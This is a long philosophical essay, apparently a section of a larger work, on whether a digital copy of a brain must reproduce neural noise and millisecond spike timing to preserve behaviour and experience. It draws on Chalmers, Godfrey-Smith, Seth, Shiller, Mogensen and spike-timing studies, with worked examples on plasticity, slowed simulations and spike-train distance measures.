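In a 1993 paper, Chalmers argues that a digital model's rounding errors are negligible beside the brain's noise. An opponent can object that in a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the system behaves differently, so an error in the tenth decimal place could eventually change what a copy says. Chalmers replies that a working mind cannot depend on the tenth decimal place, because noise is always altering it.

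Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that if noise swamps any difference smaller than one part in 10<sup>10</sup>, a simulation that tracks the brain's state to that precision, or to one part in 10<sup>20</sup> to be safe, does "as well as the system itself can reliably do". The copy might order tea on a day when the person would have ordered coffee, but noise could also have led the person to order tea.

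He accepts that a system with unlimited precision could do things no digital computer can. For example, the digits of a single physical quantity could record which of all possible computer programs eventually finish, and no computer can work that out for every program. But noise would scramble all the later digits, so no brain could use such a quantity.

Chalmers directs this argument at people who doubt that a computer could match human abilities, and he deals separately with those who doubt that it could be conscious. The argument also applies only to errors smaller than the noise. A millisecond's delay is a far larger error than one in the tenth decimal place, so whether the argument covers it depends on how noisy neurons are.

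In a footnote, Chalmers also recommends copying the distribution of the noise, meaning how often fluctuations of each size occur, because rounding errors might favour some kinds of behaviour over others. For example, two inputs a millisecond apart bring the leaky neuron to a peak of 1.90a, just short of its threshold of 1.95a. If noise makes the peak vary with a standard deviation of 0.1a, the cell still fires about 31 per cent of the time. A noiseless replacement would never fire, so it would function differently from the original cell, even though the original might have stayed silent on any single occasion.

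### Noise as part of how neurons work

Godfrey-Smith describes Chalmers's standard as a band of possible results that the copy need only fall within. He replies that the role of noise is itself an important small-scale feature of how living systems work. Neurons also change through their normal activity, so the rules they follow are always shifting. Comparing a brain and a copy over one operation leaves out how these effects compound.

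The reply works well against a copy that merely stays within the range of the noise, like the noiseless neuron. It works less well against the proposal in Chalmers's footnote, because a copy with the right distribution of noise would share this feature of the brain.

The point about change is harder to answer. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, an earlier paper by Godfrey-Smith, cites recordings from sea slugs and cultured cortical neurons to show that a neuron does not always respond the same way to the same stimulus. Its behaviour reflects its recent history, and Godfrey-Smith regards this sensitivity as raw material for learning, not mere noise. Engineers, by contrast, design computers to change as little as possible with use, except when a program changes them.

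A defender of Chalmers can take advantage of that exception by programming each artificial unit to change through use as a neuron does. But the programmers would have to know which of a neuron's variations come from chance and which from its history. If they treated the effects of history as random, the copy would vary by the right amount but would not learn from what happened to it.

Whether small errors compound depends on how closely the copy's probabilities match the brain's. If the copy had exactly the same chance as the brain of taking each possible next step, it would also have the same chance of living through each possible history, however long it ran. Suppose instead that in every millisecond the copy has a one in ten billion chance of doing something the brain's own noise would not account for. A day contains 86.4 million milliseconds, so the chance of at least one such departure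 is less than 1 per cent over a day and about 96 per cent over a year. One departure might do no harm, but Godfrey-Smith is right that a close match in a single operation does not guarantee a close match over a lifetime.

### How precisely a neuron repeats itself

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured how consistently a single neuron times its spikes when given the same input. They injected the same electric current about 25 times into a cell in a live slice of rat cortex. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at almost the same moment each time, with a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds. Small variations in the intervals between spikes then added up, and by the last spike the standard deviation had reached 31 milliseconds.

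The current was then made to fluctuate like the combined input from many synapses. Under the best conditions, nearly all the spikes in each cell now repeated to within a millisecond, through to the end of the trial. The fluctuations kept correcting the neuron's timing, so its errors did not build up.

Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs, so their experiment shows that the spike-generating mechanism adds little noise, but it does not measure the noise from synapses. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) found that neurons fire much more variably in the living cortex than in slices, and gave evidence that the spike-generating mechanism is not noisy in the living cortex either. Most of the extra variation must then come from the input.

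*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* uses a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron to estimate how much various kinds of noise spread out the neuron's spike times.

| Source of noise | Standard deviation of spike times |
|---|---|
| Chance release of transmitter at synapses | 1–7 ms, with an average of 2.5 ms |
| Variation in the amount of transmitter in each packet | 0.03–0.6 ms |
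| Chance opening and closing of ion channels | 0.02–0.15 ms |
| All sources together | About 3 ms on average |

The total ranged from 0.2 milliseconds when the voltage was rising very steeply to 10 milliseconds when it was changing very slowly. If noise shifts the voltage by an amount σ<sub>V</sub>, and the voltage is rising at a rate r as it nears the threshold, the spike moves by about

σ<sub>t</sub> = σ<sub>V</sub>/r.

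Three millivolts of noise shift a spike by about 3 milliseconds if the voltage rises by 1 millivolt per millisecond, but by 0.3 milliseconds if it rises ten times as fast. An error of one millisecond is therefore smaller than the timing noise in a neuron that drifts towards its threshold, but larger than the timing noise in a neuron driven by sudden, synchronous input. Chalmers's argument may therefore apply to such an error in one part of the brain but not in another.

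### When apparent noise is not noise

Some variation that looks like noise disappears when researchers measure more of what affects a cell. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* reports recordings from mice touching things with their whiskers. The bending and movement of the whiskers explained most of the spikes, and the variation around the moment of touch was close to the theoretical minimum.

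The variance in a cell's spike count has a minimum because it cannot fire a fraction of a spike. If a cell averages 1.3 spikes per touch, its count varies least when it fires once on 70 per cent of touches and twice on the other 30 per cent, which gives a variance of 0.21. Completely random spikes with the same average would have a variance of 1.3. Someone who had not tracked the whiskers might mistake the cell's responses to touch for noise. A copy built on that mistake would fire at random instead of in response to touch.

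Firing that looks statistically random may follow fixed rules. In the network described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons spike deterministically, yet their spike trains closely resemble random ones, even while the network holds a memory and receives no external noise.

These results narrow the range of things a brain might have done. If a neuron fired late because a whisker bent late, it probably would not have fired earlier in response to the same whisker movement. Chalmers's argument depends on variation that would remain if the brain's input and history stayed the same.

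### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found that errors in spiking spread, so even a few added or omitted spikes in a copy could affect many other neurons. From recordings in the barrel cortex of living rats, they estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes each neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

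London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. Precise spike times could carry information reliably only if neurons received very large and fast inputs, such as many synchronous spikes, but these inputs were very rare in the recordings. This fits the formula for σ<sub>t</sub>, since with several millivolts of noise, a spike's timing is precise only if the voltage rises steeply. It also supports Chalmers, because a cortex that depended on the exact time of every spike could not work with so much noise.

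Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, showed that extra spikes can also carry information. They used light to make single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice fire a few extra spikes within about a tenth of a second. About 15 per cent of the other neurons they recorded then fired more, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. When the researchers stimulated up to ten neurons in turn, a computer program could identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent by guessing. The information disappeared soon after the stimulation ended.

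The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of extra spikes raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the extra spikes would increase the response by only about 23 per cent. The recordings had a resolution of 22 milliseconds, so they show the effect of a neuron firing more often but not of a spike moving by a millisecond.

Extra spikes in one cell can sometimes affect what an animal does. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation*, call this highly surprising if the cortex is so noisy and chaotic that only averages over large populations carry information. In their simulated networks, giving slightly more weight to certain neurons allowed the stimulation of a single cell to be detected about as well as real rats detect it. They suggest that training might produce a similar weighting in the rats.

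A spike that a copy adds by mistake could change the copy's behaviour. Synapses in the original brain also add and remove spikes by chance, so the mistake alone does not make it a bad copy. It would be a bad copy if it added the same spike every time the same thing happened.

### Two futures from the same state

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues ran something close to Chalmers's thought experiment on a simulated piece of rat cortex. Their model has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, and includes chance events such as failures to release transmitter. Such failures are very common, and estimates for one type of cortical connection suggest that a spike triggers release at a given synapse only about 10 per cent of the time in a living brain.

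The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation, then continued it twice with different random numbers. They regard the two continuations as equally valid. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they would in unrelated runs.

When chance events were identical in both runs, adding a single spike still made the runs diverge, though more slowly. A tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds also made them diverge. Feedback between neurons caused the divergence. When the researchers gave each neuron a recording of its earlier input, so that changes in one cell could not affect the others, an extra spike had only a small and temporary effect.

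If the real cortex works like this, no copy can follow its original spike for spike for long. Even an atom-for-atom duplicate would soon diverge unless the same chance events happened in both brains, and the original would not repeat itself if it were returned to an earlier state. Divergence alone is therefore no evidence that a copy is poor. To judge a copy, its builders would have to compare what it does with the range of things the original might have done.

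Some features of the network remain predictable despite the chaos. In the model, the number of spikes a neuron fired usually varied much less than if the spikes had been completely random. Input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could also briefly make spike times reliable to the millisecond. A brain and its copy might therefore stay partly synchronized while looking at the same scene. *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (2018), an earlier conference summary by the same group, reports that synaptic noise still caused substantial variation in spike timing during such input.

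### Jitter and systematic delay

Suppose a neuron's spike times vary with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, as in the hippocampal model. Noise alone then makes a spike at least one millisecond late about 37 per cent of the time, so one such spike from a replacement neuron would be no reason to suspect that the replacement is inaccurate.

The average timing error of 100 spikes varies much less than the error of a single spike. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 3/√100, or 0.3 milliseconds. By chance, the old neuron would average a delay of a millisecond or more in only about one of every 2,300 sets of 100 spikes. A replacement that added a millisecond to every spike would do so in about half of all sets.

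The old cell might have produced any one of this replacement's spikes, but it almost certainly would not have produced the whole series. If the replacement instead added random timing errors with a standard deviation of one millisecond, the total spread would rise only from 3 to about 3.2 milliseconds, and the average time would stay the same.

A systematic delay is therefore the sort of bias that Chalmers warns about in his footnote. Copying the size of the brain's noise does not remove this bias unless the builders also centre the noise on the right time.

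### A worked example of learning

Learning can turn a bias in timing into a lasting change in the brain, because the strength of a synapse depends on which of its two cells fires first. A simple model of this process, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, makes the effect smaller as the interval between the two spikes grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the change in strength for an interval of t milliseconds is

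+A·e<sup>−t/20</sup> if the sender fires first, −A·e<sup>−t/20</sup> if the receiver fires first,

where A is the largest possible change. As an illustration, suppose that surgeons replace the sender with a unit that fires one millisecond late, while other inputs determine when the receiver fires.

| Original timing | Timing with the delay | Original change | Change with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
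| Sender 10 ms before | Sender 9 ms before | +0.607A | +0.638A |
| Sender 0.5 ms before | Sender 0.5 ms after | +0.975A | −0.975A |
| Sender 10 ms after | Sender 11 ms after | −0.607A | −0.577A |

If the sender originally fired 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the synapse now strengthens by about 5 per cent more each time. If it originally fired only half a millisecond before, the order reverses and the synapse weakens by as much as it used to strengthen.

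The difference grows with repetition. After 100 pairings with a lead of 10 milliseconds, the synapse has strengthened by 63.8A instead of 60.7A, a difference of 3.1A. If the surgeons' unit instead had random errors with a standard deviation of one millisecond, the total would typically be off by only about 0.3A, because the effects of early and late spikes largely cancel.

Jitter is more disruptive when the two spikes are very close together. If the sender leads by half a millisecond, the same random errors would make it fire second about 31 per cent of the time. On average the synapse would still strengthen, but by only a little over a third as much as before.

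A delay does not always bias learning either. If every interval between the two cells were equally common, the many small shifts towards strengthening would cancel the few large reversals. The bias arises when some intervals are more common than others, for example because both cells respond to the same event in a regular order. Even then, the interval between them would not change if both replacements responded to that event a millisecond late.

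Godfrey-Smith's point about compounding could also apply to these changes. A stronger synapse may make the receiving neuron fire sooner after the sending neuron, and in this model a shorter delay strengthens the synapse further.

Real synapses are more complicated. Cui, Prokin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of STDP to spike timing jitter*, point out that experiments on brain slices usually repeat exactly the same interval, whereas firing in a living brain is irregular. According to *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity*, a rule based on three spikes described experiments with more natural patterns better than a rule based on two. Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, recorded from intact rats and found that the effect of timing depended on reinforcement. The 5 per cent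 figure therefore shows how a delay could affect learning, but does not predict how much a real synapse would change.

### Whether the brain could correct a bias

Brains can compensate for some disturbances. Neurons tend to keep their average activity within a certain range, a form of homeostasis. They can do this by strengthening or weakening all their incoming synapses by the same proportion. If the late replacement made a receiving cell too active, this process might bring its firing rate back to normal.

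Scaling would not necessarily correct the pattern of connections. Suppose a cell has two synapses of strength 1, and the delay raises one of them to 1.05. Scaling both down so that they add up to 2 again gives strengths of about 1.02 and 0.98. The total is back to normal, but the first synapse is still 5 per cent stronger than the second. Scaling also cannot restore the right order of strengths if one synapse has weakened when it should have strengthened.

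Relearning can be more specific because it responds to particular mistakes. A patient who kept missing a ball could practise until the new timing no longer mattered. Similarly, people wearing earplugs that delayed sound in one ear partly recovered their sense of direction. Practice is less likely to correct a bias that causes no mistakes.

Even a full recovery of behaviour might leave the brain organised differently. Chalmers discusses people whose rewired visual pathways make colours look different to them. If they adapt, forget the change and behave exactly as they did before, he sees little reason to think that their old organisation has returned, since the rewiring remains in their brains. A brain that had learned to work around its late neurons would be in a similar position, so organisational invariance would not guarantee that its experiences were the same as before.

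### A plausible continuation and an identical one

Noise supports the claim that a copy can be a plausible continuation of a person. If the copy responds, and changes through use, with the same probabilities as the brain, it will do and learn things that the person might have done and learned. It can meet this standard even if its choices differ from the original's within minutes.

Noise gives a reason to reject the claim that a copy will be an identical continuation. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, even two runs of the same model from the same state diverged.

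A copy whose synapses have drifted because of a systematic delay falls between these cases. The person might have ended up with similar synapses after a different job, a long illness or years of practising the violin, so the copy may still be someone the person could have become. This standard is looser than Chalmers's, which allows only for different noise. Someone would have to decide how large a change to allow, and several changes within that limit can add up to one that exceeds it.

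Neither standard shows what the copy would experience. To infer experience from abilities, Chalmers also needs the principle of organisational invariance. Suppose the copy is organised as the brain would have been if its noise had been slightly different. If the principle is true, the copy has the experiences the person would have had with that noise.

Godfrey-Smith can agree that noise would make a person's experience vary a little and still doubt that the copy's experience falls within the same range. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* attributes any difference in experience to the internal workings of living and artificial systems, and treats differences in behaviour as consequences of those workings. The copy's behaviour could therefore stay within the range that noise allows the brain while its internal workings fell outside that range.

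## Whether the timing must be in the machine or only in the model

A software copy of a brain can reproduce every spike time, with the right amount of noise, and still differ greatly from the brain in when things physically happen. The program stores spike times as numbers, so it may record that two neurons fired together although the processor computed one spike before the other, and it may take an hour to compute one second of brain activity. Simulated time is the time that passes inside the model, and physical time is the time the machine takes to compute it. An error of a millisecond in simulated time can change what the model does next, while the machine may fall an hour behind in physical time without affecting the model.

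### Three ways to run the same twelve milliseconds

In the earlier example of four neurons, A fires when a light flashes, B and C fire 5 milliseconds later, and D fires 12 milliseconds after the flash. Three machines can reproduce this pattern exactly in simulated time and still run it very differently.

One machine has a separate circuit for each neuron and runs everything 3,600 times more slowly than the brain, so a simulated second takes an hour. Neurons B and C fire together 18 seconds after neuron A, and neuron D fires 43.2 seconds after A. The machine's physical timing preserves the order of firing, the 5-to-12 ratio of the delays, and the coincidence of B and C.

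*Parallel events computed in series.* Another machine has a single processor that updates a million neurons one after another. Each step advances the model by a millisecond and takes a second to compute, at a microsecond per neuron. The machine computes every new state from a list of the old ones, which it keeps until the step is finished, so updating B before C doesn't affect the result. In physical time, however, B and C may be almost a second apart, and their order depends only on their places in the list. The ratios between intervals stay roughly the same, since B comes 4 to 6 seconds after A, and D comes 11 to 13 seconds after A.

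*Irregular pauses.* A third machine has a circuit for each neuron and takes a second per step, but its operators pause it for an hour after step 5 to use the power elsewhere. B and C fire together 5 seconds after A, and D fires 3,612 seconds after A.

| | Order in physical time | Ratios of durations | Simultaneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything slowed equally | Survives | Survive | Survives |
| Parallel events computed in series | Survives between steps, arbitrary within a step | Survive to within about a step | Lost |
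| Irregular pauses | Survives | Lost | Survives if the whole machine stops at once |

Real computers usually combine all three. They perform many operations at once, but far fewer than a brain does, and their operating systems keep interrupting one program to run another.

### One demon for a whole brain

One of Chalmers's arguments implies that simulated time is enough. It uses a version of Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. In Chalmers's version, the rules simulate a brain neuron by neuron. He starts with the brain and replaces each neuron with a demon that plays the same causal role. He then replaces two neighbouring demons with one that does the work of both, and continues until a single demon maintains the entire organisation, perhaps as marks on paper. He thinks it implausible that experience would change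 or disappear along the way, for the same reasons as in his case of the switched circuits. In his view, the experience belongs to the system as a whole, and the demon does not share it.

Two demons can change the states of B and C at the same moment, but once they merge into one demon with a pencil, it has to change one state before the other. If experience survives the mergers, it does not need physical simultaneity.

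The mergers cannot all take place in a working brain, because the demons would have to keep pace with the remaining neurons. A demon that updated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain every millisecond would have about 12 femtoseconds (12 millionths of a billionth of a second) for each. Light travels about 3.5 micrometres in that time, less than the width of most neurons' cell bodies. The argument can avoid this problem if separate demons first replace all the neurons, then slow down together, and only then begin to merge. But it then needs the further premise that slowing the whole system does not change its experience. Chalmers does not list a change of speed among the changes that preserve causal topology, though his list ends with any change that does not alter the pattern of interaction.

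### Slowing that nobody inside can notice

The usual reason for thinking that speed doesn't matter is that a uniformly slowed mind could not tell. Suppose every delay and time constant in a brain grows by the same factor k. The leaky neuron's time constant τ becomes kτ, and two spikes that used to arrive a time d apart now arrive kd apart. The voltage used to peak at a(1 + e<sup>−d/τ</sup>), and it now peaks at

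a(1 + e<sup>−kd/(kτ)</sup>),

which is the same number. With k at 3,600, two spikes 3.6 seconds apart in a cell with a time constant of 36 seconds still bring it to 1.90a. Every neuron fires on the same occasions as before, and the system passes through the same states in the same order, including whatever state amounts to judging that a second has gone by.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all the neural activity in the life of a woman called Simone, and that people later simulate her life at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If the material of a mind doesn't matter, he says, one may expect every run to produce the same experiences.

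Simone's copies could not detect pauses or serial execution either. If a copy stops for an hour between two steps, none of its states reflects the pause. So someone who thinks that uniform slowing is harmless but that long pauses would break up an experience cannot use what the copy notices as evidence for that difference.

The argument also allows a difference in experience that no copy could report. Godfrey-Smith holds that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs slightly. By the same reasoning, a pain that lasted one second in the original might last an hour in a copy running 3,600 times more slowly, and the copy would sincerely say that it had lasted a second. Chalmers's case of the switched circuits does not rule this out, because it counts against a change from red to blue that an attentive person fails to notice, and the slowed pain could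 have the same quality throughout. Anyone who finds the hour-long pain absurd has a reason to doubt that the extra millisecond changes the experience.

### Sequence without duration

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that an algorithm fixes only the sequence of its steps. There could be "a microsecond or a million years" between one step and the next, and the computation would be the same. A brain cannot pause like that, because living cells have to work continuously to resist decay. Seth adds that experience flows rather than stuttering from one state to another. He concludes that an algorithmic description leaves out something that matters to both brains and experience.

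In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists fine-grained timing relations among the things a brain may do that are not computations in Turing's sense. If consciousness depends on them, a machine made of other materials might still be conscious, provided its parts physically had the same timing relations. But a digital simulation of a brain would guarantee consciousness only if consciousness were a computation.

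Seth is right about algorithms, and the three machines above could all run the same one. The algorithm includes the brain's milliseconds as numbers in the model, and in a model of the leaky neuron a gap of 3 milliseconds instead of 1 can determine whether the cell fires. But the algorithm does not specify how long the machine takes to run it. To show that the machine's speed matters to experience, Seth needs more than the fact that cells resist decay. That fact explains why a brain cannot stop for an hour and carry on, but not why a machine that can stop should lack experience while it is running.

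The flow of experience is weak evidence too. An experience of red is not itself red, and Mogensen suggests that an experience of something as continuous might likewise have gaps. Seth says he has no conclusive argument that life is necessary for consciousness, and he calls his position a minority view.

### Rhythms that exist only as numbers

Godfrey-Smith thinks that a computer's hardware can give the network of signals between neurons a kind of physical reality, but that the brain's large-scale rhythms are harder to transfer. In a brain, these rhythms are coordinated flows of charged particles back and forth across billions of cell membranes, and a program can represent them in its calculations without producing any such flow.

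The electrical changes in ordinary computer memory do not rise and fall with the brain wave they represent. Suppose a program stores the wave's strength as a binary number. When the strength rises from 7 to 8, the number changes from 0111 to 1000 and all four digits flip. When it rises from 8 to 9, only one digit flips. In a serial machine, the values that make up the wave at one simulated moment also change at different physical moments.

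In the model, however, the numbers for the rhythm affect when the model's neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythm. If rhythms matter because they influence spikes, a good simulation includes that influence. For Godfrey-Smith's view to hold, rhythms must matter in some further way, such as by contributing to an overall pattern of brain activity that he thinks resembles how things feel at a moment. The serial machine has no such physical pattern at any one moment. Chalmers could answer that many inputs still modify one overall state of the model, and that nobody has shown why the unity of experience should require physical events to happen together.

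Godfrey-Smith thinks a suitable machine would need new hardware. The sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect how its rhythms kept going, and its nodes would need something like cell membranes. The machine would not have to be fully alive. It also might not have to run at the brain's speed, since a physical rhythm can be slow and still involve many parts at once.

### An atlas that takes a thousand years

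Serial machines face another objection, unrelated to rhythms. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, asks what it takes for a machine to have a brain's organisation. On the most permissive view, any way of dividing the machine into parts and states will do, as long as they follow the right rules.

One of Shiller's examples against this view is an atlas that shows the state of every neuron in one brain. Each year the editors use the last edition to work out what every neuron would do next, and publish the result as a new edition. If each edition advanced the brain by a millisecond, one second of its activity would take a thousand years. On the permissive view, the sequence of atlases has the organisation of a conscious brain, but Shiller thinks it is plausibly not conscious.

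Shiller suggests that this is because the parts of such systems lack integrity, rather than because the atlas is slow. Shiller also proposes several conditions that a genuine implementation might have to meet, three of which bear on how computers run a model.

- *Causal integration:* the parts should bring about their own changes. Neurons stimulate one another, whereas ink on a page and data in memory stay as they are until an editor or a processor changes them.
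- *Continuity:* the same material should play the same part over time. A computer may store a model neuron's state in one place on one run and somewhere else on the next.
- *Attachment:* it should be settled which material a part consists of while it plays its role. A system that passes each stage of its work to whichever processor happens to be free fails this condition.

A machine with a dedicated, active circuit for each neuron could meet all three conditions at any speed. A single processor that updates passive data fails the first condition, even if it runs much faster than a brain. On this account, the single processor is inadequate because its model neurons do not act on one another, and the loss of simultaneity is only a consequence of this.

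Chalmers's single demon fails the same condition, since marks on paper are passive. But Chalmers can point out that the demons merge one pair at a time, and ask at which merger the experience fades or stops. Shiller's conditions mostly come in degrees, so they give no obvious answer. He is somewhat ambivalent about most of them, and has found it hard to think of cases that violate just one and still provoke a strong intuition.

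### How integrated information theory picks a time grain

Integrated information theory, one of the two theories tested in the large 2025 experiment on synchrony, has a stricter criterion. Under this theory, a system is conscious if its parts together constrain its past and future states in a way that the parts separately do not. The criterion applies to physical causes, so times recorded only in a model do not count.

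The result depends on the length of the time step. Over a microsecond, one neuron's state makes no difference to another because no signal has had time to arrive, while over a minute, hardly any trace of the earlier state remains. The system's causal power over itself is greatest at some length in between. According to the theory, that length is the grain of the system's experience, and descriptions at any other grain are irrelevant to what it feels.

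If this is right, Godfrey-Smith is wrong to say that no grain is the correct one. A one-millisecond delay would matter if and only if it altered the causal structure at the grain where causal power peaks. If that grain were 30 milliseconds, for example, many such delays would leave every neuron in the same state at every step. But nobody can calculate causal power for a whole brain, so the theory does not yet supply a figure for the grain.

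A machine with a circuit for each neuron, slowed 3,600 times, would reach its peak at a step 3,600 times longer and have the same causal structure there. Uniform slowing would therefore do no harm, but serial execution would, because the physical causes in a processor and its memory are structured differently from those in the brain they simulate. Shiller reports that the theory's chief proponents expect a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary processor to be unconscious, but certain complex structures of logic gates to be conscious. Many people find the theory hard to accept because the simulation could talk about itself as a person does, while the gates could not.

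### Keeping up with the world

A copy with a body, or even just a camera, can find out that it is running slowly. If simulating one second takes an hour, the copy will see the second hand of a wall clock go round sixty times in each simulated second.

In "Fast Thinking" (1987), a reply to Searle, Dennett argued that speed is essential to practical intelligence. A creature that makes sense of its surroundings too slowly to look after itself is not intelligent in that sense, however complex its reasoning. Suppose a person needs half a second to see a ball coming and catch it. The slowed copy would need half an hour, and the ball would have landed long before then. Dennett allowed that organic materials might be the only ones fast enough for a mind like ours, in which case the material would matter because of its speed.

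A slow copy that always misses the ball lacks an ability the original had, which gives a functionalist a reason to include physical time in a mind's organisation. But the copy regains the ability if the world slows down too, for example because the same computer simulates the ball. The copy needs the right ratio between its own speed and the speed of the events it deals with. Serial execution doesn't prevent this if the processor finishes each step in time, though an irregular pause can, because a real ball keeps moving while the machine waits.

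### Felt time in a faster copy

Electronic hardware might also run a copy of a brain much faster than the original. Some philosophers argue that such a copy would experience more subjective time per hour, so an hour of pain would be far worse for it than for us. Mogensen rejects the conclusion about welfare.

He first separates felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. He then considers two accounts of what the feeling of time consists of, which apply differently to a faster copy.

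On the cognitivist account, time seems to slow down when our thoughts run unusually fast compared with the events we perceive. This may be why drivers who lose control of a car often say that a few seconds seemed like minutes. A copy that was suddenly sped up would have the same impression if it perceived the ordinary world, but not if its surroundings were simulated and sped up with it.

The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends the quantum account, on which experience comes in discrete frames and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. If each frame lasts 450 milliseconds, a person has 8,000 of them in an hour. A copy running a thousand times faster would have 8 million in the same hour, though a simulation of a given whole life would contain the same number of frames at any speed.

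Mogensen finds both accounts attractive but thinks neither shows that felt duration in itself makes a pain worse. How fast someone thinks seems irrelevant to how bad a pain of fixed intensity is. The number of frames seems irrelevant too, because a mind with continuous experience would have no comparable frames to count, yet a long pain would surely still be worse for it than a short one.

Frames might matter if there were unconscious gaps between them. Suppose each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and is followed by a gap of y milliseconds. Packing the moments closer together can increase the time spent in pain by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. With moments of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 10, the limit is about 1.33, so running the copy a million times faster could not make an hour of pain a million times worse. Even this increase would only be more clock time spent in pain.

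The possibility of gaps also affects the slowed copy. In a typical processor, each operation takes a brief time, and the circuits then wait for the next clock tick. Lowering the clock rate lengthens the waits but not the operations. If experience occurs only while states are changing, the slowed copy has the same amount of pain as before, with longer gaps in between. If experience continues through the waits, as the picture on a screen stays lit between updates, a one-second pain could last an hour. The copy would give the same reports in both cases.

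### Circuits that keep their own time

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by building hardware whose physical behaviour supplies the timing. A one-nanofarad capacitor discharging through a 10-megohm resistor has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the same as the leaky neuron's. The charge leaks away by itself, so no processor has to calculate how much of an earlier input remains. Two such circuits can respond at the same physical moment. Nobody can pause them for an hour between steps, because the charge would be gone when they restarted.

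Neuromorphic chips, which have physical counterparts of neurons and synapses, can work in this way. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes an analogue circuit from 1991 that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. More recent designs use memristors, which can serve as artificial synapses. A memristor's conductivity changes with the current that flows through it, so past activity alters how strongly it passes on a signal.

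A computer running a model of a neuron stores numbers that match the neuron's voltages. An analogue chip has real voltages, which rise and fall through physical causes similar to those in the neuron. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* therefore treats analogue chips with memristors as candidates for duplicating neural structures, not just simulating them, when duplication is judged relative to simple models of neural computation. A chip that ran at half speed could still qualify if the model specifies only the proportions between durations, but not if it specifies durations in milliseconds.

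Neuromorphic systems do not necessarily reproduce neural timing physically. SpiNNaker2, a system with up to 10 million artificial neurons, uses digital processors that each calculate the behaviour of many neurons. An analogue chip would not necessarily satisfy Godfrey-Smith either, because he wants large, diffuse patterns of activity as well as signals between cells. But it would come much closer to meeting Shiller's condition of causal integration, since its artificial neurons physically act on one another.

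A drawback of physical timing is that it depends on the particular piece of hardware. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the chips relied on where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. A program can make B and C fire at exactly the same simulated time on any computer that runs it, but two analogue circuits can only fire at nearly the same time, and how nearly depends on their parts. A resistor that is 1 per cent too large gives a time constant of 10.1 milliseconds instead of 10, the same mismatch as between the old cell and the surgeons' replacement in the earlier example.

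## How exactly existing brain models reproduce timing

To test how well a brain model's timing matches a real brain's, researchers need recordings of the brain's spikes and a way to measure how much they differ from the model's. Good measures exist, but so far researchers have tested the largest models mainly against firing rates, slow images of activity, and behaviour.

### The distance between two spike trains

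A spike train is the series of times at which a neuron fires. In 1996, Jonathan Victor and Keith Purpura proposed a measure of the distance between two trains. The documentation for Elephant, a software library for analysing neural recordings, defines this distance as the lowest total penalty for turning one train into the other. Adding or deleting a spike adds 1 to the penalty, and moving a spike adds q per millisecond.

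Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, and its copy fires at 11, 20 and 33 milliseconds.

| q (per ms) | Cost for 10 → 11 ms | Cost for 20 → 20 ms | Cost for 30 → 33 ms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Very large | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When q is 1, moving the last spike would add 3 to the distance between the two spike trains, whereas deleting it and inserting a new one adds only 2. Replacing a spike always adds less than moving it by more than 2/q milliseconds, which is 20 milliseconds when q is 0.1 and 2 milliseconds when q is 1. When q is 0, only the number of spikes matters, so the copy counts as perfect. When q is very large, only one of the copy's spikes counts as correct.

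The choice of q can also change which of two copies is closer to the original. Suppose one copy fires all three spikes a millisecond late, and another fires the first two exactly on time but misses the third. For any q below 2, the late copy's distance from the original is 3q, while the other copy's distance is always 1. The late copy is therefore closer if q is below 1/3, and the other copy is closer if q is above 1/3.

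Whoever compares two spike trains has to choose q, because the trains don't determine it. Victor and Purpura looked for the value that best separated a neuron's responses to different stimuli. That value indicates how precisely one has to read the neuron's spikes to tell those stimuli apart, but another task may require a different precision, and the value doesn't show what precision matters to experience. The measure fits Godfrey-Smith's view that "how exact?" has an answer only once someone has chosen a purpose and a tolerance.

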